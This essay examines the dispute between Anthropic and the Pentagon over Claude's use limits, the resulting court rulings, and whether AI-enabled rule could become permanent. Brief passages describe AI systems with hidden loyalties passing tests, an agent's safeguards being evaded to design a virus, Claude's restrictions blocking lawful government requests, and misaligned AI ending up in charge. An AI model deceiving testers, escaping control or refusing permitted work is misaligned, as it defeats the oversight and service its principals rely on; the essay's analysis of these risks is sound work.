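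Much of this argument is prediction. Thompson says that his argument does not depend on believing in American democracy, and Smith expects any state, elected or not, to try to seize frontier AI once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. They are probably right, since rulers have seldom tolerated private armies that could beat their own. But the prediction only gives a company a reason to be careful, much as a shopkeeper who expects a gang to burn down the shop has a reason to pay. It also applies as much to the Chinese government as to the American one, so it is not a reason to want the state to win.

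Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argues that the state should have the last word because voters can remove the politicians who command the army but not Anthropic's executives. A democracy that lets executives decide how it fights has given real power to people nobody elected. Thompson quotes this argument and calls it a good one. Anduril sells to the Pentagon and might gain from a rule that suppliers do what the customer asks, but that does not make the argument wrong. Hobbes would have argued instead that divided control of force leads to war, which applies even where rulers are unelected.

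### The nuclear comparison

Thompson concedes that current models do not rival the American military, so his claim that AI is a decisive source of force was a forecast when he made it, but it has since become more plausible. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its first Mythos model, for defensive cybersecurity, and it briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying the model around the same time, although the NSA is part of the department that had just blacklisted the company.

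A nuclear bomb is a poor comparison for AI sold to the public. A bomb has one use, whereas businesses use Claude for tasks as different as writing code and answering customers. States have also kept bombs to themselves, partly by controlling a few rare materials. A company that sells an AI model to anyone with a credit card is sharing most of the model's power, though it decides on what terms. Smith recognizes the difference and also compares AI to cars, which the public may drive because the economy depends on them, even though a car can kill people in a crowd.

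In the second half of his essay, Smith is most frightened of the companies' customers. He imagines an angry teenager who gets around an AI agent's safeguards and has it design a lethal virus and order a sample from a laboratory. This danger is a good reason for the state to control what companies may release, but it has little to do with the terms of a military contract. If anything, it calls for more safeguards in the product.

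Thompson's support for open models, which anyone can download, also fits badly with the comparison to nuclear weapons. He favors them because he thinks the best defense against AI is more AI, and few people would say the same about nuclear weapons. He could reply that open models would remedy the concentration of power he fears. But if they keep up with the best private models, no company will have decisive force, and the first premise of the argument against Anthropic will be false.

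The comparison works much better for a system that a company keeps to itself. If one firm alone had an AI that could disable a country's power grid, the firm would hold something like a weapon, whatever its contract with the Pentagon allowed. A state worried about its monopoly on force should therefore look first at companies' unreleased models. The dispute over Claude, by contrast, concerned a model the military already had.

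### Refusing and ruling

The idea of a monopoly on force comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who in 1919 defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force in a territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. Private companies build most American weapons without threatening this monopoly, because they are not allowed to use those weapons.

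A company that declines to supply something is not using force. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. The Pentagon found other contractors, and Google gained no control over the drones. Anthropic likewise wanted to keep Claude out of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and did not claim a right to run its own.

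An army that has built its plans around a product is in a weaker position than one still choosing a supplier. The Ukrainian army's dependence on Starlink suggests that a supplier who can withdraw during a battle has some control over it. Whether Anthropic had such power is partly a question of fact. According to undisputed evidence in the California case, Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The two limits were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. However, Anthropic trains every new version, and training affects which requests a model refuses.

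Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. This proposal is more troubling, because if a commander has to call a company during an attack, the company is taking part in command. Michael's account is the best evidence for Thompson's side, but it counts only against the procedure for exceptions, since Anthropic could have kept the two limits without offering exceptions by phone.

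Luckey also points out that if a contract allows autonomous weapons for defense, someone must decide what counts as autonomous and what counts as defensive. He asks whether a carrier group is defending anything when it sits off the coast of a country that considers it a threat. Whoever interprets the contract has power over the operation, and Luckey does not want a company to have that power. But "lawful" also needs an interpreter, usually the executive's own lawyers, who often work in secret. Thompson himself notes that Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks showed the NSA to be aggressive and creative in deciding what surveillance the law allowed.

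Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, accepts much of the argument. In a post that Smith quotes, he agrees that the military should probably not sign contracts that limit its policies, and that companies should not ask it to. He thinks the department should have canceled the contract and said why. Instead, it threatened Anthropic's business, telling every company to accept its terms or stop doing business. Ball regards this as an attack on private property.

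Ball's position shows that the conclusion that no company may set terms is ambiguous. It could mean that the state should refuse to sign such terms, or that it may punish a company for proposing them. Refusing to sign is enough to protect a monopoly on force when other suppliers are available, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that there were many. Justifying punishment requires a further argument, perhaps that the supplier is irreplaceable, but a government that cannot replace a company has a strong reason not to destroy it.

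### The executive and the rest of the state

The argument is about the state, but the demand for unrestricted use came from the executive branch. Hobbes would have seen no difference between the two, since he wanted one undivided sovereign. The American Constitution makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to raise, fund and make rules for armies, and courts can hold an order unlawful.

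The Supreme Court faced a similar question in 1952. President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, arguing that the army needed steel. The companies sued, and the Court ruled 6–3 that he could not take the mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Private owners had defied the commander in chief in wartime over a material essential to fighting, and another branch of the state took their side, but this did not make the companies sovereign.

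The same division matters to Luckey's argument from democracy. Congress has voted neither to allow AI surveillance of Americans nor to ban it. Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a scale that lawmakers never had to consider. Thompson shares this worry and wants Congress to address it with new laws and stronger oversight. Until Congress does so, a government that demands AI for all lawful uses is taking advantage of gaps in the law that voters did not choose.

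Defenders of the department can fairly reply that Congress did not vote for Anthropic's limits either, and that it can cut off funding if it dislikes how the executive uses its powers. Congress had set no rules on the matter, so each side was applying its own. The lack of rules weakens the claim that the department spoke for the people, but it gives Anthropic no authority.

Congress has also provided ways to override a supplier. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national defense orders ahead of others. Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Claude without the limits. It is unsettled whether the law can force a company to change its product or terms, and the government never tried. Still, such a statute is one way to give the state the last word, with Congress defining the power and courts able to review how officials use it.

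### Could an unelected company be a useful check?

Federal judges, jurors, and the soldiers who may refuse a criminal order are unelected too. A democracy can benefit from such people if their power is mostly to say no and the public can eventually overrule them.

In 2006 *USA Today* reported that Qwest, a telephone company, had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order. The newspaper also reported that other large carriers had supplied theirs, though some of them denied it. The NSA kept collecting records, so the refusal mainly protected Qwest's own customers. In 2015 a federal appeals court found that the law the government was by then relying on did not authorize the program, and Congress ended bulk collection the same year. Qwest's refusal now looks sensible, even though the company was unelected and could not stop the program.

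A simple calculation shows when refusals can work. Suppose a government can ask n suppliers for an AI system, and each independently refuses with probability r. It ends up with nothing only if all of them refuse, which has probability

rⁿ.

If the government has four possible suppliers and each has a 50% chance of refusing, all four will refuse about 6% of the time. If its purpose is so bad that each has a 95% chance of refusing, all four will refuse about 81% of the time. Companies can therefore block what almost all of them find intolerable, but one company with unusual scruples can block very little, which is roughly what one would want from an unelected check.

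Real suppliers watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. If the government ruins the first company to refuse, and each of the others' chance of refusing falls from 95% to 60% in response, they would all refuse only about 20% of the time. Punishing one refusal can therefore weaken the check more than removing that company from the market would. With a single supplier, the decision to refuse would depend on one executive's scruples or politics, and the calculation would be no reason for reassurance.

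Companies can also refuse for bad reasons, such as dislike of the party in power or fear of losing customers abroad. Some of Anthropic's critics think it wanted favorable publicity. Even then, an open refusal before signing a contract is fairly harmless, because officials know about it and can go elsewhere. But if a company secretly alters a product or withdraws it in the middle of an operation, nobody has time to respond.

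### From contract to blacklist

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic clearance for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual rules to let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

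In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on its own, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

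Relations worsened after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir, a contractor whose platform included Claude, about Claude's role in the operation. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but Michael said the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working.

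Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security in one case and as essential in the other. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

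The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose computers it depends on. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed the ban.

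Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Agencies had already begun to drop Claude, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

### Two statutes and two courts

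The department relied on two laws that let it exclude risky technology suppliers. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in a federal trial court in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
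| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, take data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the department, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. For months, one designation was suspended while the other was in force.

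Lin made her ruling permanent in August. She found the evidence for the § 3252 designation slim. It was essentially a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, did it himself. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the government dropped that claim once Anthropic explained how the model worked. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

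The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. Michael's memo tied that distrust to the company's increasingly hostile manner in the press. Lin held that the measures violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government, and that the government should have heard the company's side before imposing them. She also held that § 3252 covers covert sabotage and hacking, and that a supplier who argues openly about a contract is not an adversary. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could cancel a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

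Lin in effect forbade the punishment, but she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the department free to use another supplier, which was Ball's remedy.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, had filed a brief for the department in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Lin's answer was that the department tests each new version of Claude and decides when to install it. Testing may not settle the matter, because a model with a hidden loyalty could behave normally in every test, but that concern applies to every AI supplier, including the ones that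 signed.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He read § 4713 to cover any person who might manipulate a product so that it fails to do what the government needs. He accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but thought them irrelevant.

Anthropic had argued that it had no "kill switch". Katsas replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior through training, and that the department will need new versions because it cannot use AI "trapped in amber". He added that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One incident involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin had examined the same incident and noted that Anthropic worked promptly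 to fix the problem.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department could exclude Anthropic before hearing from it because speed was necessary, and that Anthropic had since made its case and lost. On free speech, Katsas found that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because Anthropic publicly supported AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Congress had deceptive and subversive acts in mind. Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Henderson also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

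Each side has a point about the statute. Congress wrote "any person" in § 4713 where § 3252 has "adversary", which supports the majority's view that a supplier need not be hostile. But designing a product always involves deciding what it will not do. If "manipulate" covers every such decision, almost any supplier could qualify, and the more specific words in the list would add little. Henderson's reading seems slightly better.

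The two courts considered different measures, so their views of why the government acted conflict less than they seem to. Lin considered Trump's ban across the whole government and Hegseth's order to every military contractor, along with the insults that came with them. A dispute over one contract term does not explain measures that broad. The majority in Washington considered an exclusion from the department's own supply chain, which that dispute explains more easily. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in § 3252.

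On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

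For now, the § 4713 designation remains in force, but the § 3252 designation does not. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained in July that § 4713 can apply across the government but covered only the department's contracts in Anthropic's case. Contractors generally have to check for Claude in that work and report any use they find within three business days, but they can still use it for other customers. Some may stop anyway, since lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised them to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

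### What each victory would permit

If the majority's reading stands, a future secretary could use it against many other suppliers. A satellite company that limits where its service works is deciding when to deny that service, as is a drone maker whose software prevents flights near airports. The secretary would have to find a risk to national security and conclude that no milder measure was reasonably available, but the majority was deferential on both points. One reader of Smith's essay noted that a Democratic administration could designate SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril.

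The reading would also affect proposals to train AI to refuse unlawful orders. A company whose model refuses to help shoot peaceful protesters would not breach a promise to support all lawful uses. But the model might refuse a lawful order by mistake, and the majority treated uncertainty about whether Claude would perform as a reason to exclude it. A cautious supplier might respond by training its model to refuse nothing. The government would then lose a safeguard against its own worst officials without any legislature having voted to remove it.

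The government's power would still have limits. The law covers what agencies buy, so a secretary could not use it to forbid private companies from dealing with each other. A supplier with good evidence that officials were punishing its speech could still win, because the majority rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim on the facts.

If Anthropic wins, the department could still cancel its contracts with the company and require every new supplier to accept all lawful uses. It would lose a fast way to remove a supplier that is open about its limits on use from hundreds of contractors' products. Instead, it would have to write exclusions into its contracts or use the ordinary procedures for barring a supplier, which give the company notice and a hearing. The majority thought examining every contractor's use of Claude would bring delay, expense and uncertainty. These are real problems in a war,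 and they would get worse if one company's model became much better than the rest.

The legal grounds for a victory would matter too. If Anthropic won because "manipulate" has a narrow meaning, Congress could change the law the next year to give the secretary the power he wanted. If Anthropic won on free speech grounds, Congress could not authorize officials to punish a supplier for its opinions, though the department could still refuse to buy from a company that rejected its terms.

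Neither result would give a company the last word. Congress could pass a law allowing or banning either of the uses Anthropic refused, and Anthropic would have to obey it. A victory for the department would let the secretary punish a supplier's open refusal without waiting for Congress to decide. Thompson and Smith give good reasons for letting the state overrule a company, but those reasons do not require letting one official do it alone.

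## What makes a failure survivable

After Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit, it could still ask the full court to reconsider, sell to other customers, lobby Congress and wait for another administration. If the judges were wrong, their mistake was damaging but correctable. A country that gives its government too much power, or leaves too much of it with a private owner, may have fewer ways to recover. So it can be sensible to risk a bad failure that people could reverse to avoid a milder one that they could not.

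A failure is survivable if it leaves people alive and able to notice, resist and reverse it. This is separate from how bad the failure is while it lasts. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, and Europe recovered. A dictatorship might kill far fewer people and still be worse if nobody could ever end it.

### Tests of survivability

Whether a society can recover from a failure depends first on how many people die. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. Single countries have recovered from worse. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that the Khmer Rouge had the highest death rate of any totalitarian regime, and that 75% of Cambodians were still alive after three years of its rule.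 But the number of survivors is only a rough guide to how well a country will recover. The Khmer Rouge singled out educated people, and a country that has lost most of its doctors and teachers will recover more slowly than the death toll suggests.

A failure is also easier to survive if people can leave. Those who leave save themselves and deprive the rulers of workers and taxpayers. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because about three million people had already left. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* objects to a world state partly because people it harmed could not "vote with their feet". When a private owner holds the power, leaving means doing without the owner's product. Ukrainian soldiers who relied on Starlink could not do that in the middle of a battle.

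The philosopher Karl Popper cared most about whether people can remove their rulers. In Der Spiegel (1987), he wrote that there are only two forms of state: those whose people can get rid of a government without bloodshed and those whose people cannot. He thought it more useful to ask how institutions can keep bad rulers from doing too much damage than to ask who should rule. Majority rule alone is not enough to prevent such damage. Club Troppo's *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010) quotes Popper's imagined example of people under six feet tall voting that everyone taller must pay all the taxes.

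Shareholders can often dismiss a chief executive peacefully, but the people the company harms usually cannot. They have to rely on a legislature or a court to limit what the company does. So a company can pass Popper's test as long as a working state protects the people the company affects, but it fails if it captures that state.

Outside rivals can also help a society recover from tyranny, by overthrowing the regime or by showing its subjects that people live better elsewhere. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues that a worldwide totalitarian government would face neither danger and could therefore last longer than any earlier tyranny.

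None of this helps if people cannot see that something has gone wrong. Popper wanted politics to have the critical spirit of science, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Caplan points out that officials in totalitarian governments, by contrast, are afraid to report bad news because warning of a disaster looks like disloyalty, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A company's secrecy about its unreleased models also makes failures harder to see.

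Finally, one failure can lead to the other. Frightened people may accept a dictator who promises order, as Hobbes thought they should, and a dictatorship that collapses can leave nobody in charge. A failure that looks survivable by every other test may still be very dangerous if it tends to lead to one that is not survivable.

### Severe and permanent failures

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes three ways humanity could permanently lose its potential. People could die out, civilization could collapse and never recover, or civilization could survive in a terrible form that nobody can change, which Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia. An EA Forum article explains that he divides such dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the result but no one can escape it alone, as might happen if competition forced every country to sacrifice its citizens'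 welfare. In an enforced dystopia, a minority imposes its wishes on everyone else. In a desired dystopia, most people approve.

A failure that people want is the hardest kind to fit with older political thought, because Locke and Popper both assumed that someone would want a bad government gone. If rulers could shape people's beliefs thoroughly enough, elections could continue without correcting anything. Outsiders should also be slowest to diagnose this kind of failure, because doing so requires them to say that most people in a society are wrong about their own lives.

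People who warn of a permanent disaster often show only that it would be severe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the failure to recover is a separate step that needs its own evidence. Anyone who claims that AI surveillance would be permanent has to explain why later generations could not dismantle it, and anyone who claims that an engineered plague would do permanent damage has to explain why the survivors could not rebuild. The second explanation may be harder to give. Grey and Segerie cite work suggesting that a collapse with no recovery is possible but extremely unlikely.

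A failure becomes permanent through lock-in, a condition in which a set of rulers, values or institutions can no longer be removed. *What is lock-in?* collects several definitions of the term. Ord defines it as key features of a civilization becoming almost impossible to change. This doesn't specify who must be unable to change them, so it is unclear whether a dictatorship is locked in if every powerful person could restore elections but none wants to. Another definition avoids this problem by using only probabilities. It counts a feature as locked in once the feature's long-run future, previously uncertain, has narrowed to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. By that definition lock-in can be good, for instance if it secures basic rights for everyone.

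### What has ended dictatorships

Caplan's chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat", examines why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last. He uses "totalitarian" to mean governments that tried to remake human nature, such as Hitler's, Stalin's and Mao's. Ordinary authoritarian governments, which mostly want obedience, have lasted much longer.

Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany. Caplan thinks Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and would probably have ruled for life if he had followed the less aggressive foreign policy his own generals favored. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their governments were very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Change came when they died. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave laborers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work more or less for themselves. Caplan concludes that new leaders could have sustained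 these systems but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for them.

Those leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer societies were richer and happier. Senior party members were especially likely to see this because they travelled more. A regime could shut out the world, as Albania did, but it would then learn nothing from other countries and fall behind, perhaps so far that those countries could overthrow it at little risk. Totalitarian rulers therefore had to choose between exposing their successors to foreign ideas and becoming weak.

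A single totalitarian world government could stagnate safely because it would have no richer neighbor to envy or fear. A few totalitarian blocs, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable. Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within the next thousand years and lasts at least another thousand at 5%. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if it drops to one. He admits these figures are guesses, but they imply that he gives a single world state at most a one-in-five chance, because anything higher would push the total above 5%.

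The evidence for this account is thin. There were few totalitarian regimes, and Caplan counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as essentially one observation. A leader's loss of faith is also hard to separate from the economic troubles that caused it. Gorbachev began his reforms in an economy that had stagnated for years, so the system's poor economic performance may have mattered more than Caplan allows.

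North Korea is a harder case for him. It has passed power from father to son twice without liberalizing, although South Korea is vastly richer. Its nuclear weapons now make an invasion very dangerous. The regime has therefore withstood succession, the example of a richer neighbor and the threat of foreign conquest, at least for now, without advanced AI. It still depends on human soldiers and officials, and on trade with China.

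### How AI could make rule permanent

Caplan, writing before modern AI, doubted that better surveillance would prolong totalitarian rule. Stalin's successors kept the population in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so the main threat came from secret skeptics inside the party who might one day lead it. Caplan worried more about technologies that could identify such skeptics or prevent them from emerging, such as brain scans and genetic screening, and about drugs that might keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

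AI offers a more direct solution, because AI systems could serve as the officials and soldiers. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues in three steps that a sufficiently powerful institution could then preserve its goals for millions of years.

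The institution first has to remember what its goals are. Written constitutions leave later readers to guess what the authors would have thought about new problems. An institution with AGI could store a whole artificial mind that understands the goals in detail, and start it up again whenever a difficult question arose. Copying errors would not build up, because computers can keep several copies and go with the majority. If each copy has an independent chance ε of being wrong, the chance that most of three copies are wrong is

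3ε² − 2ε³.

With ε at 1%, this chance is about 0.03%, and with five copies it falls to about 0.001%. Copies in different places would also survive a local disaster.

The next step is to make sure the AI systems doing the work stay loyal. They have to learn new facts, and learning might change their values. The institution could repeatedly reset them to an earlier, well-tested state. It could also have fresh copies check the decisions of more experienced ones, and test each system in simulated emergencies that it could not tell from real ones. If some argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could prevent them from hearing it. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophy, science and social change altogether.

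The last step of the argument, defense, assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power, perhaps because most of the world's major powers agreed to create it. Loyal AI systems would run everything it needs, so a strike or mutiny could not hurt it. If necessary, it could assign an AI to watch each person. The paper estimates that renting computing power similar to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost nearly $88,000 a year, several times the average world income. Watching everyone would become affordable only if computing got much cheaper or the world much richer, and the paper expects both after AGI.

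A worldwide institution that used AI officials and controlled all research would guard against each of the causes that ended earlier regimes. It would have no foreign rivals. Its AI officials would not grow old or refuse orders out of sympathy for a crowd. Because it controlled all research, new technology would be less likely to upset it.

### Doubts about lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that lock-in will be feasible, not that it is likely. They are most confident about preserving information and resisting attack, and less sure that AI systems can be given the right goals and keep them. Their method of voting among copies removes errors that occur independently, but copies of the same model share the same flaws. A new situation that misleads one copy may mislead all of them, and they would then vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Testing might catch some of these cases, but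 people can't test for situations they haven't imagined.

This is not entirely comforting, because power would not necessarily return to the public if an institution's AI drifted from its founders' goals. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that if people never learn to control advanced AI and build it anyway, misaligned AI systems will probably end up in charge. The public would then still be powerless, even though the founders' plan had failed.

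80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* ranks the problem somewhat below the organisation's highest priorities because it would require several unlikely steps. A regime would have to gain control over much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. Several countries have nuclear weapons and would resist the first step. However, the regime would not need to do all this at once. It could secure itself for a few decades, use that time to become safe for a few centuries, and continue from there.

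It is also uncertain how much succession matters. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging. But the average includes many weak rulers overthrown by their own officers or rivals, while Caplan's argument is about rulers like Stalin, whom nobody managed to remove. The finding suggests that AI soldiers who never mutiny would prolong an ordinary dictatorship more than a cure for aging would.

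Some lock-in may be desirable. A constitution that no government could suspend would be very stable, but people could still change everything else by voting. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests building institutions that withstand everything except a few approved sources of change, such as elections or moral reflection. A dictator would use largely the same techniques, so developing them is risky. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among several developments that could have extremely persistent effects and are fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes. Its author is not very confident that such events will occur.

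### A model of recovery

A simple formula shows how much the chance of recovery can matter. Suppose a failure does harm d each year. Let r be its recovery rate, the chance per year that society leaves the failed condition. Let δ be the discount rate, the rate at which later harm counts for less. After t years, the chance that the failure continues is e^(−rt), and harm in that year has weight e^(−δt). Adding up all future years gives

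expected loss = ∫₀^∞ d e^(−rt) e^(−δt) dt = d/(r + δ).

Failures A and B are hypothetical, and either could be a dictatorship or a period of private domination. Failure A does 10 units of harm a year and has an annual recovery rate of 5%, so it lasts 20 years on average. Failure B is milder, at 4 units of harm a year, but its annual recovery rate is only 0.1%, so it lasts a thousand years on average.

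| Discount rate | Loss from A | Loss from B | Loss from A if it can turn into B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 196 | 2,000 | 492 |
| 5% a year | 100 | 78 | 98 |

At the low discount rate, B is about ten times worse than A, although A does more than twice as much harm in any given year. The ranking reverses at about 3.2%, so A is worse at the high rate. Two people could therefore agree on everything about both failures and still disagree about which to avoid, because one of them cares less about the distant future.

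A discount rate of 5% is normal for a business investment, but here it would make harm a century from now count for less than 1% of the same harm today. Many philosophers think that when someone lives should not affect how much their suffering matters. They can still accept a small discount rate, because something unrelated to its rulers might end society first. A rate of 0.1% a year would fit that reasoning. Harm a century from now would then count for about 90% of the same harm today, which makes recovery very important.

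The last column of the table supposes that A has a 1% chance each year of turning into B, perhaps because people tired of disorder accept a dictator. If L is the loss from B, the loss from A becomes

(10 + 0.01L)/(0.05 + 0.01 + δ).

About one in six cases of A would eventually become B. At the low discount rate, this raises A's loss from 196 to 492, so most of that loss comes from what might follow A. At the high rate, A's loss falls slightly because B is then the smaller loss.

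Nobody knows the recovery rate of a form of rule that has never existed, and this uncertainty raises the expected loss. Suppose B's recovery rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. At the low discount rate, the loss is about 364 in the first case and 3,636 in the second, so the expected loss is 2,000. Most of that comes from the second case, in which B is more stable. Calculating the loss from the average recovery rate, about 0.5%, would give only about 660 and miss two-thirds of the expected loss.

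The formula also assumes a constant recovery rate. Real regimes may become easier to remove as their founders die or, as *AGI and Lock-in* predicts, harder to remove as they improve their methods. The formula leaves out one-time losses too. Recovery does not bring back the dead, so r cannot replace the first test, about how many people die.

### Choosing when the odds are unknown

A society has to choose its institutions before it knows who will abuse them. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, compares a strong state with a restrained one. The losses already account for how long each failure would last.

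| | Rulers abuse power | Private actors abuse power |
|---|---|---|
| Strong state | 100 | 10 |
| Restrained state | 40 | 60 |

A very cautious person might choose the state whose worst outcome is less bad. That is the restrained state, where the loss is at most 60, compared with 100 under the strong state. This rule needs no probabilities, which is useful when nobody has good estimates, but it also ignores good estimates when they exist. Someone following it would still choose the restrained state if abuse by rulers had a 1% chance, even though the expected losses would be about 11 under the strong state and 60 under the restrained one.

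Another rule is to minimize the maximum regret, where regret is how much more a society loses than it would have under the best choice. If rulers turn out to be abusive, the regret from choosing a strong state is 60. If private actors turn out to be abusive instead, the regret from choosing a restrained state is 50. This rule therefore also favors the restrained state, but only narrowly. If private abuse under a restrained state caused a loss of 75 instead of 60, the regret rule would favor the strong state, while the worst-case rule would still favor the restrained one.

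Expected loss weights each possible loss by its probability. Let p be the probability that rulers are the abusers and 1 − p the probability that private actors are. The strong state's expected loss is 10 + 90p and the restrained state's is 60 − 20p. The two are equal when p = 50/110, or about 45%. The strong state is the better choice when p is below that, and the restrained state is better when p is above it.

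This calculation assumes that p is the same whichever state is chosen, which is doubtful. A strong state attracts people who want to abuse its power and gives officials more opportunities to do so. Suppose p would be 30% under a restrained state, giving an expected loss of 54. If p were also 30% under a strong state, the expected loss would be only 37, and the strong state would be clearly better. If the strong state's greater power raised p to 50%, the expected loss would be 55, and the strong state would be slightly worse. Disputes about frontier AI often depend on the size of this effect, but people who argue for or against state control seldom estimate it.

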